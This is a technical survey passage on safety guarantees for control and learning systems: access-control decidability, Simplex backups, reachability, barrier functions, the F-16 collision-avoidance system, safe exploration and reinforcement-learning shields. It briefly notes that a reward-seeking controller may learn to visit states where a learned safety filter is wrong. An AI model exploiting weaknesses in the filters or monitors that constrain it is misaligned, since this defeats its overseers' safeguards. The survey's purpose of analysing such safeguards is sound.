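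A right *leaks* if a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it before. Leaks are often harmless, and Sam causes one when he shares his file with Joe. But he needs to know whether the right could then spread to people he doesn't trust. Harrison and colleagues suggest that he delete himself and everyone else he trusts from the table, then ask whether any sequence of commands by the remaining subjects could leak the right. A monitor that controlled every command could refuse the one that leaked it, but Sam has no such control, so he has to know the answer before he shares the file.

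Their proof makes the table simulate a Turing machine, a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each subject represents one cell of the tape and owns the subject for the next cell. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Each command checks these rights and changes them as one step of the machine would, and a command can create a new subject when the machine needs more tape. One particular right enters the table only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always determine whether a right can leak could therefore always determine whether a Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. Harrison and colleagues add that, for one particular set of commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting table.

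The question is decidable if the commands are simple enough. Harrison and colleagues proved this for *mono-operational* systems, in which each command performs only one operation. A command can create an object or enter a right, but not both, so it cannot create a new subject and mark its place on the tape in the same step. They argued that the shortest route to a leak needs no deletions and at most one new subject, which limits how many commands an algorithm has to consider. With g kinds of right, s subjects and o objects, their limit is g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 commands before the leak. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later showed that the argument is wrong to ignore deletions, because deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. The proof needs correcting, but the question is still decidable.

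Forbidding commands that create subjects or objects also makes the question decidable, because the table then has only finitely many possible contents. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and solving it probably takes exponential time. The limited memory of real computers therefore doesn't make the question easy, but a well-chosen set of commands can make it much easier. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system in 1976 for which the time needed to answer grows only in proportion to the system's size.

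Restricting the commands makes it possible to work out which actions lead to violations, and pruning the tree then removes those actions. Harrison and colleagues compare this restriction with the design of programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, so language designers choose from a class of grammars that can be tested reliably. Likewise, an agent's designers have to settle which operations it and the other parties can use before anyone tries to compute a safe region. The restriction can also rule out useful and harmless commands. Even Harrison and colleagues' model of file creation in UNIX is not mono-operational, because one command both creates the file and makes the user its owner.

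## 1998 to 2026: Safety filters for aircraft, cars and robots

An aircraft's position and speed vary continuously, so nobody can list its states one by one. The software that flies it best may also be too complicated to verify. Since the 1990s, engineers have dealt with this by leaving the main controller unchanged and adding a simpler component that can overrule it.

### A simple backup for a complicated controller

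Seto and colleagues described the Simplex architecture in 1998, and in 2001 Sha summed up its principle as using simplicity to control complexity. An unverified complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor watches the state and, when necessary, switches to a simple, verified backup controller. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have applied Simplex to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics.

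The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the machine safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, keeps the machine in recoverable states forever. For example, if a car is heading for an obstacle at 20 m/s and its backup can only brake, at 5 m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is at least 40 metres away.

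Switching at exactly 40 metres is too late, because the monitor checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it checks every half second and the complex controller can accelerate at 3 m/s². Between two checks, the car can travel 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s, from which it needs 46.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the car is closer than 56.6 metres at a check. In general, designers shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the state can move in one time step.

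The recoverable set also depends on the backup. A backup that brakes at only 3 m/s² needs 66.7 metres to stop, so it has to take over in many states from which harder braking would still have worked. The complex controller cannot operate in those states, even though they all lie in the car's safe region.

The backup must also keep working when the complex controller fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers share a processor, a fault in it can disable both. *S3A*, which assumes that malware has infected the complex controller, puts the backup and the monitor on a separate chip.

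Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that engineers need not verify the backup in advance if the system checks the backup's commands while running. For example, before a car carries out the complex controller's next command, the backup could produce a series of commands meant to bring the car to a halt afterwards. If a simulation of the new command followed by this series is safe, the car carries out the new command and stores the series. Otherwise it follows the series it stored last time, which has already passed the check. Errors in the backup therefore don't make the car unsafe, as long as the simulation is accurate.

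### Safety as a contest with the disturbance

Simplex confines a machine to the states that one particular backup can handle. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the whole safe region by treating safety as a game. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) traces the method to the theory of differential games, in which two players steer the same moving system.

The designers first choose a margin l(x), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in unacceptable ones. For the car it can be the distance to the obstacle. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the machine will ever have, starting from x, if the controller acts to make that minimum as large as possible and the disturbance acts to make it as small as possible. The safe region is the set of states where V is zero or more.

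Suppose full braking slows the car by between 5 and 8 m/s², depending on the road surface. The controller does best by braking fully, and the worst disturbance keeps the deceleration at 5 m/s² throughout, so the value at distance d and speed v is d − v²/10. At 20 m/s, the value is +20 from 60 metres away and −10 from 30 metres away, so at 30 metres the car is in a doomed state.

When there is no such formula, a computer can work backwards as in the deletion algorithm, but with a number for each state in place of "kept" or "deleted". If time moves in steps, the calculation starts with V₀ = l and repeats

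Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(f(x, u, w)) },

where f(x, u, w) is again the state that follows x after action u and disturbance w. The states with a negative Vₖ are the ones that the deletion algorithm would have deleted by round k. In continuous time the same recursion becomes a partial differential equation with an added inequality.

The value of V measures how much room is left, and the direction in which V rises fastest determines the safest action. A filter can leave the controller's actions unchanged while V is well above zero and impose the safest action when V gets close to zero.

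The drawback, as with viability kernels, is the size of the grid. Six dimensions need a trillion cells, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each, and each round of the calculation has to update every cell.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that brakes fully at the last moment is safe but uncomfortable for passengers. Control barrier functions make the intervention gradual. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed the method with cars as the intended application.

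The designers choose a smooth function h that is non-negative exactly in the region where the machine should stay. They also choose a function α that increases steadily and is zero at zero. The filter permits an input u only if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

On the boundary, where h = 0, the condition does not allow h to fall, so the machine cannot cross. Further inside, h may fall, but the maximum rate shrinks as h approaches zero. A function h is a control barrier function only if every state in the region has at least one input that meets the condition, which is the requirement that closure places on permitted actions.

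For the car, let b be the greatest braking and h = d − v²/(2b), the distance left over after an emergency stop. If the car brakes at rate u, then d changes at rate −v and v changes at rate −u, so

dh/dt = −v + vu/b.

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives

u ≥ b(1 − α(h)/v).

With v = 20 m/s, b = 5 m/s² and α(h) = 0.5h, a car at 60 metres has h = 60 − 40 = 20 and α(h) = 10, so it must brake at 5 × (1 − 10/20) = 2.5 m/s² or harder. The table gives the minimum braking at other distances for the same speed.

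| Distance | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | accelerate at no more than 2.5 m/s² |
| 80 m | 40 m | do not accelerate |
| 60 m | 20 m | brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 50 m | 10 m | brake at 3.75 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | 0 m | brake at 5 m/s² |

If the driver never brakes harder than the filter requires, h halves about every 1.4 seconds and never reaches zero.

The filter then applies the permitted input closest to the one the controller asked for. At 60 metres it turns a request to brake at 1 m/s² into 2.5 and leaves a request for 3 alone. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the general problem as

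minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where u_nom is the controller's request, f(x) is how the system moves by itself, B(x) is the effect of the input, and α is now a constant. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve fast enough to repeat many times a second.

Braking smoothly makes the filter somewhat less permissive. At 60 metres the car has 20 metres to spare, so a maximally permissive filter would not make it brake yet. With α(h) = 2h the car could coast until 50 metres, but the required braking would then rise from zero to the maximum over the next ten metres.

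The harder problem is finding h. The obvious choice for the car, h = d, gives dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the braking. A common remedy, a high-order barrier function, applies the condition twice. With the same α, it first requires 0.5d − v to stay non-negative, and applying the condition to that quantity gives u ≥ v − 0.25d. At 50 metres and 20 m/s, this requires braking of 7.5 m/s², which is more than the car can deliver, so the filter permits no input even though the car could stop with ten metres to spare.

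In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address this conflict between safety conditions and the limits of brakes or engines. For linear systems, they derive tests that certify in advance a region where the filter can always find an allowed action, and they find conflicts that no tuning of α can remove. Another remedy is to compute h. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines barrier functions with the value function of a reachability game, which already accounts for the limits on the input, but computing it again requires a grid of states.

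The safe set also needs a margin for disturbances. If the designers assumed the brakes would deliver 5 m/s² and they deliver only 4, a car that begins its emergency stop at d = 40 metres needs 50 metres to stop. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a somewhat larger set than intended. Staying within that larger set prevents a collision here only if the designers measured d to a line at least ten metres in front of the obstacle.

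A filtered machine can also stay safe but fail at its task. Suppose a robot heads for a goal directly behind a round pillar. The filter cancels the robot's forward motion as it reaches the pillar, and since the controller commands no sideways motion, the robot stays there indefinitely. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with endless loops and paths that run off to infinity, for controllers that would reach their target from any starting point without the filter.

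*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still recommends Simplex for machines with little computing power, because filters can chatter (rapidly switch their commands back and forth) and computing reachable sets during operation is slow.

### Automatic recovery in the F-16

The most extensive record of actual use comes from a system that overrides human pilots. Between 1992 and 2004, the US Air Force had 34 accidents in which a working F-16 flew into the ground, killing 24 people, according to Fabara (2012). Typically the pilot had lost consciousness in a hard turn or become disoriented.

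Engineers first tried warning pilots. Amy Burns, a programme manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that six successive warning systems had not changed the accident rate. An unconscious pilot cannot react to a warning, and the systems warned so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) had already identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the technology.

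The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014, resembles Simplex with the pilot in place of the complex controller. Its backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Skoog (2009) describes the calculation in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The computer predicts the path the manoeuvre would follow from the aircraft's present state, including the delay before it takes effect. It compares that path with a profile of the highest ground ahead, taken from a stored map. If the path would meet the profile, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

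The designers measured an aircraft's closeness to a crash in seconds, because an altitude that is safe in level flight can be too low to recover from a steep dive. To find out when an intervention would annoy pilots, they had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they became uncomfortable. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) report in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Burns said that pilots did not want to come closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The team therefore set the system to act when 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained, by which point an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

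Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* ranks the system's three requirements as do no harm first, do not interfere second, and prevent collisions third. Doing no harm can require the system to stop acting. The FAA VAIL Project explains that such a system switches itself off if it cannot verify the reading of the aircraft's attitude, because a wrong reading could make it steer into the ground. Pilots can also switch it off. The designers gave up a strict guarantee of preventing collisions so that pilots would leave the system on.

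Airman Magazine reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure in the tests that ended in 2010. A Lockheed Martin engineer who had worked on the design since 1989 was aboard the last flight. He told Wright-Patterson Air Force Base that the aircraft had flown low enough to kick up dirt from the desert floor without setting off the system.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* claims 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch repeated the higher figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system.

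At least two of these pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete it, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science. The Center still credits the system with saving their lives.

A count of rescues also doesn't show how often the system fails, because it lacks a denominator. Pete Mapes, the Air Force doctor who revived the programme after 2003, had rejected an earlier accident study for the same reason and collected the data on flying hours himself. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes doesn't establish the failure rate, because Lyons and colleagues describe 98 per cent as a design figure, measured against past accidents.

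The system also cannot work if the aircraft's mission computer, which supplies its data, has failed. A former instructor made this point in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) after a Taiwanese F-16V that did not yet have the system crashed in January 2026. He warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence.

Its specification covers only collisions with the ground, so a pull-up could take the aircraft into the path of another. The laboratory built a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions, which chooses from nine manoeuvres. It then had to combine the two systems so that neither would avoid one kind of collision by causing the other, a problem the van on the icy hill also had.

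Nuisance interventions remain a research problem. A barrier-function filter is a nuisance if α makes it intervene while there is still plenty of room, as the car's filter does at 60 metres. To avoid this, *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) varies the barrier's behaviour with the main flight parameters.

### Learned value functions

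The F-16 does not need to compute its whole safe region because it has one good recovery manoeuvre and a map. Keeping three aircraft from colliding is harder. If each is described by two position coordinates and a heading, together they have nine state variables, and a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10¹⁸ points.

*DeepReach* (2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. The network is trained until its output nearly satisfies the equation that holds for the true value function. The computation required then depends less on the number of dimensions than on how complicated V is. More recent work uses such learned functions on machines that have to react as they move. *From Space to Time* (2025) adapts them to changing disturbances by treating variation from place to place as variation over time, and Derajić's 2026 work uses learned safety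 representations for robot navigation.

But the guarantee depended on V being correct in every state, and a trained network only approximates V. If someone can prove that the network's error never exceeds ε, they can recover part of the guarantee, because any state with an estimate of at least ε has a true value of at least zero and is therefore in the safe region. The action may still be wrong, because it depends on the slope of V, and an estimate can be close to V everywhere but slope the wrong way in places.

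Engineers usually cannot prove a bound on a large network's error, so they rely on sampling. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) is one attempt to provide formal assurances for DeepReach's results. A simple version of the idea is to draw 10,000 states at random from the supposed safe region and simulate the learned controller from each. If none of the runs ends in failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of the region's states lead to failure, assuming the simulator is accurate.

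That statement applies to states drawn at random, which is not how a controller visits them. A controller that is learning to maximise a reward may learn to visit the states where the filter is wrong, if the actions the filter allows there earn more reward. The original guarantee held for any policy the agent followed, and sampling cannot ensure that.

The full guarantee can still hold if a learned controller only proposes actions and a reliable check decides whether to carry them out. In one case study by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks fly groups of simulated F-16s and sometimes issue unsafe commands. The aircraft provably never collide, because the check simulates each command before the aircraft follow it.

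## 2012 to 2018: Safe exploration and shields for learning agents

The F-16's recovery system protects pilots who already know how to fly, but a program that learns by trial and error starts without such knowledge. Without outside help, it can discover that an action is disastrous only by taking it.

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent repeatedly observes the state, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. It tries to maximise the total reward, usually giving later rewards less weight. Researchers model its environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and the agent usually doesn't know them.

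Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table that estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state. The agent corrects these estimates a little after each try. To fill in the table, it has to try actions whose results it doesn't know. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls this exploration, and calls using the best action found so far exploitation. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, writes that random exploration inherently contradicts any guarantee of safety. For this reason, engineers still train such agents for vehicles and robots mainly in simulation.

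Penalizing accidents in the reward doesn't solve the problem, because the agent has to have accidents to learn about the penalty, and it may keep having them afterward. In an experiment in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent crossing a slippery floor beside lava learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

### Keeping a way home

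Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, start from how people learn dangerous skills. A novice with a remote-controlled helicopter lifts it barely off the ground and puts it down again, and at first stays low enough to land safely by switching it off. Most exploration algorithms of the time had no such precautions. Their guarantees assumed that the MDP is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot take off again after a crash.

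Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the agent to preserve its ability to return. Certainty would be too much to ask, since some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the machine. They call a policy *δ-safe* if an agent that follows it, and is then recalled at a random time T, can get home with probability at least δ. In symbols, there must be a return policy πᵣ such that

E[Pr(the agent reaches home from S_T by following πᵣ)] ≥ δ,

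where S_T is the state in which the recall finds the agent. The average covers both the agent's luck so far and its uncertainty about which MDP it is in.

The definition applies to whole policies because a list of safe states would not be enough. Suppose a robot must cross a bridge to explore, and each crossing carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster. Five round trips give it a 90.4 per cent chance of getting home, and six give it 88.6 per cent. At a safety level of 0.9 it may make five trips but not six, although both plans use the same states and actions. A set of states could express this limit only if each state also included the number of crossings.

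The return policy must also be the same for every MDP that the agent considers possible. Suppose one of two tracks leads home and the other leads into a pit. A way home certainly exists, but a robot that doesn't know which track is which has only an even chance of choosing it.

Averaging the possible MDPs into one is another shortcut that fails. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked. A locked door stays locked, so the robot's chance of getting home is 50 per cent however often it pushes. In the averaged MDP, each push opens the door with probability one half, so ten pushes almost always succeed.

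Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. In their proof, an agent must get home through a row of barriers, each with three gates. Whether a gate is open depends on a hidden yes-or-no fact, and the same fact can open one gate and shut another. The agent has a chance of getting home only if some combination of facts opens at least one gate in every barrier. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the 3SAT problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

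Their solution is to compute a lower bound on the chance of return. They do use the averaged MDP, but they charge the agent a penalty for each action whose effects are uncertain:

σ(s, a) = Σ E[min(0, P − E[P])].

Here P is the unknown probability of moving from s to a given next state, and the sum covers all the next states. For the door, the penalty is 0.5 per push, which cancels the 0.5 chance of getting through, so the algorithm does not rely on the door. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home from each state, then finds the best exploration policy that keeps the bound above δ. Computers can solve both problems efficiently.

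The bound is conservative. In one of the paper's grid worlds, only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block the way back, so a step is safe with probability 0.8, but the algorithm overestimates the risk by a factor of two.

They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km stretch of Mars. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, in 15,000 steps.

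| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that relied on the averaged MDP without penalties did as badly, even with a required chance of 0.98. These figures come from a single landscape, but the safety requirement also increased the area explored in randomly generated grid worlds. Planning took about 6 seconds per step at the 0.98 level, compared with 1.6 seconds without the requirement.

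### Growing a safe set from a seed

Turchetta and colleagues reduced the computation by separating the question of which states are safe from that of how to travel between them. Their agent knows where each action leads but not which states are safe. A state s is safe if its safety value r(s) is at least a threshold h. The agent can measure r(s) only by visiting s, and its measurements are noisy.

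If r could change abruptly from one state to the next, no measurement would ever justify stepping onto new ground. Turchetta and colleagues therefore assume that r changes by at most L per unit of distance, a condition known as Lipschitz continuity. They also model r as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that turns scattered measurements into an estimate with a margin of error for every state. Let l(s′) be the lower end of that margin at a state s′ in the known-safe set, and let d be the distance between two states. A new state s passes the safety test if some such s′ satisfies

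l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.

For example, suppose a rover needs ground with a firmness of at least 10, and firmness changes by at most 2 per metre. If the rover is confident that the ground under it has a firmness of at least 16, every point within 3 metres is firm enough. If further measurements raise that lower limit to 18, the distance grows to 4 metres.

A state that passes the test joins the set only if the agent can also reach it in one step from the existing set and return through states that pass the same test. A crater floor that is firm and one step away is still excluded if the walls are too steep to climb.

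The agent then picks the state it is most uncertain about, among those whose measurement could enlarge the set, and goes there by the shortest safe path. It takes a measurement, recomputes the set and repeats. The set grows from a small seed of states that someone has already declared safe, whereas the control theorists' deletion algorithm starts with a larger set and removes states. The result can be smaller than the safe region, because it leaves out states from which the agent cannot return.

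Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never visits an unsafe state. With the same probability, it needs only a finite number of measurements to find every state that any equally accurate algorithm could safely have reached. They tested the algorithm on Martian terrain at the coordinates Moldovan and Abbeel had used, but with 1-metre squares instead of 20-metre ones. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold was set at 25. It explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of a crater from which it could not have returned. The rover quickly got stuck when they removed the returnability condition. When they removed the safety condition instead, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move.

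However, the theorem does not cover these runs. Turchetta and colleagues tuned the statistical model to the terrain and used a fixed margin of error, although the theorem requires the margin to grow. They aimed for safety at each step instead of the theorem's guarantee of safety over the whole run, because the theorem's settings made the rover too cautious.

Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, dropped the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. They count a state as safe if the agent can get back from it to a known safe state. They apply the smoothness assumption to movement, so if a drone takes the same action from two nearby states, it must end up in nearby states. The agent takes an action only if every outcome consistent with its experience is safe. This guarantee is not probabilistic, but it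 requires someone to supply limits on how sharply outcomes can change, and it fails if those limits are too low.

### How to build a shield

These exploring agents learn the safe region as they go. Alshiekh and colleagues, whose 2017 preprint appeared at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2018, compute it before the agent takes its first step. They build a shield as follows:

1. Translate the specification into an automaton that reads each observation and action and enters an error state as soon as the agent breaks a rule.
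2. Describe the environment with a second automaton, the *abstraction*, which records what the agent may observe after each action. It must err on the side of including too much.
3. Pair the states of the two automata to form a game. In each round the environment chooses the next observation and the agent then chooses an action. The agent wins if the specification automaton never enters its error state.
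4. Compute the winning region, the game's version of the safe region, with the deletion algorithm.

Alshiekh and colleagues then turn the winning region into one of two kinds of shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of the actions that keep the game in the winning region, and the agent chooses from it. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe action.

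A post-posed shield works even with a fixed policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. During training, though, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn from an action that it chose but the shield replaced. Alshiekh and colleagues consider assigning the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, and even a penalty does not guarantee that it will. The shield therefore has to stay on after training in both cases.

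The agent can also give the shield a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. This leaves more of the choice to the agent and lets it update its estimates for several actions at once.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues' main example is the hot-water tank with the valve that must keep each setting for three seconds. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, so the agent has to learn when to open the valve to save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, so its level, in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99.

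Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, the tank gains 2 litres per second and loses none, so the level rises by 6 litres. From 93 litres it reaches 99, which is still acceptable, but from 94 it reaches 100, which is not. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres.

Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can flow out. The level can fall from 4 litres to 1, or from 3 to 0, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4. This is safe because an open valve lets in at least as much water as can flow out.

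The same arithmetic gives the permitted actions at every level, once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds:

| Level in litres | If the valve is closed | If the valve is open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open it | keep it open |
| 2 to 3 | either | keep it open |
| 4 to 93 | either | either |
| 94 to 97 | keep it closed | either |
| 98 to 99 | keep it closed | close it |

The game used to build this shield has 602 states, most of them in the winning region, and building the shield took less than a second. At most water levels, the agent is free to look for the way to run the heater that uses the least energy.

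### Correctness and minimum interference

The correctness proof applies the closure argument to the game. From every state in the winning region, some action keeps the game inside the region whatever the agent observes next, and the shield allows only such actions. The agent therefore never breaks a rule, as long as the abstraction is correct.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield removes only the actions it has to. If it removes an action, the environment must have had a way to force a violation after that action, and because the specification is a safety property, the violation would come after finitely many steps. The proof constructs a second MDP that fits the abstraction and everything the agent has observed so far, and in which every sequence of events that the abstraction allows has some chance of happening. Taking the action in this MDP would risk a violation whatever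 the agent did afterwards. Since the agent might be in that MDP, the shield has to remove the action.

This proof measures interference against the abstraction, which can allow for much worse conditions than the real environment produces. If the tank's inflow never exceeded 1 litre a second, the agent could safely open the valve at 96, but the shield would still block it above 93. The shield also treats a one-in-a-million violation like a likely one. Researchers later developed shields that take probabilities into account.

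### Learning behind a shield

A learning algorithm can still converge when a shield restricts its actions. Alshiekh and colleagues combine the environment and the shield into a single MDP, in which each state includes the shield's state. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one, and it finds the best policy that the shield permits.

For learning to converge under a shield, the agent generally has to see the shield's state, because otherwise the same situation could have different consequences for reasons hidden from it. When a post-posed shield has to pick a replacement action itself, it must also do so with probabilities that don't change over time. *RECREG* (2026) extends convergence for Q-learning to a shield that changes during training, under conditions that include the agent visiting every state-action pair infinitely often.

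Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated settings:

- In a 9-by-9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The shield took 2 seconds to compute. In a 15-by-9 grid with a moving opponent, it took 0.6 seconds. Only unshielded robots ever received negative rewards. In the larger grid, only a robot that ranked three actions and received no penalties for unsafe choices found the best path.
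- A car learned to drive around a block without hitting the walls, with a shield that also took 2 seconds to compute. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded one never crashed and learned faster.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but not while it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers aboard. The shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged.
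- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, and those with a shield found it much sooner.

Shielding plausibly speeds up learning because the agent spends no time on actions that end in disaster. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* adds that shielded agents survive longer in each episode, which helps when rewards are rare. But the effect depends on the rule. In *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents controlling a mine's pump learned much faster when their shield strictly enforced a rule to pump at high water, but a shield that did not strictly enforce it gave no such advantage. In the same paper's Seaquest experiment, every shielded agent learned faster and scored higher than the unshielded one, unlike in the 2017 experiment.

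Shields can also make an agent worse at its task. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a post-posed shield typically overrides the agent only when it is about to do something unsafe, and the safe action it substitutes may be far from the best.

Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that the main drawback of their approach is that it needs a model of which actions are unsafe and when. In the grid-world experiments, they gave the shield a precise model, so the results show how a shield performs when its model is correct.

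### When the world stops fitting the model

The agent wins the game if the environment does something that the abstraction excludes, which would mean that the model is wrong. Without this rule, the environment could win any game by making an excluded move, such as filling the tank in one second, and the winning region would be empty.

The clause also determines what the shield does after such an event. Suppose a worn valve lets in 3 litres in one second. The abstraction allows at most 2, so the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a *paradise state*, in which the agent has already won. The safety guarantee therefore lapses when the tank behaves abnormally. Every action now counts as winning, so the shield as constructed permits them all, including opening the valve at 99 litres.

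Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, make the check on the model an explicit part of the agent's decision. They start with a computer-checked proof that certain control choices keep a system safe as long as it obeys given differential equations. Software then derives two monitors from this proof, each with its own proof of correctness. The *controller monitor* checks whether the original proof covers a proposed action in the current state. The *model monitor* checks whether the equations could have produced the change from the previous state to the new one, given the action taken. For example, a car that accelerates at 2 m/s² for one second should be moving 2 m/s faster.

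Before each choice, the model monitor checks whether the step the agent has just completed fits the equations. If it does, the agent chooses only among the actions that the controller monitor accepts; otherwise, it may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer call this *justified speculative control*. They reason that once the model is wrong, there is no proof that the verified actions are safe, so the agent may do better by experimenting.

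That reasoning has limits. A car that brakes less well than expected on a wet road does not match its model, but braking is probably still better than a random action. The monitor also detects a mismatch only after it has happened. The restriction returns as soon as a step fits the model again, but safety may no longer be guaranteed, because the theorem covers only runs in which every step fits. For example, an unexpected push may already have left the car too close to the one in front to stop in time.

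Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another and can accelerate, brake or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they ran the learned policies from 12,848 starting states. In the first experiment, the car's motion matched the model exactly. In the second, random errors reduced the distance between the cars by 2 units with a probability of 5 per cent.

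| Outcome | Accurate model, monitored | Accurate model, ordinary | With errors, monitored | With errors, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 | 5 | 10,561 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 | 12,359 | 2,242 |
| Followed steadily | 473 | 72 | 484 | 45 |

The monitored agent almost never crashed, but from 96 per cent of the starting states it lost the car it was supposed to follow. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the ordinary agent, but according to their figures it fell behind more than five times as often. It followed the car steadily from more starting states than the ordinary agent did, but from fewer than 4 per cent of them.

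They also tried guiding the agent when the model fails. The model monitor measures how far the observed step is from what the equations allow, and the agent earns more reward the smaller that distance is. With errors half the time, this reduced the number of starting states that led to a crash from 41 to 34. With errors 5 per cent of the time, the number fell from 3 to 2, too small a difference to mean much.

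A follow-up, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, addresses environments that no single model describes. It introduces model updates that preserve the safety proof, so an agent can consider several possible models and still have a formal guarantee.

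## 2016 to 2025: Saying which real-world effects are safe, and checking for them

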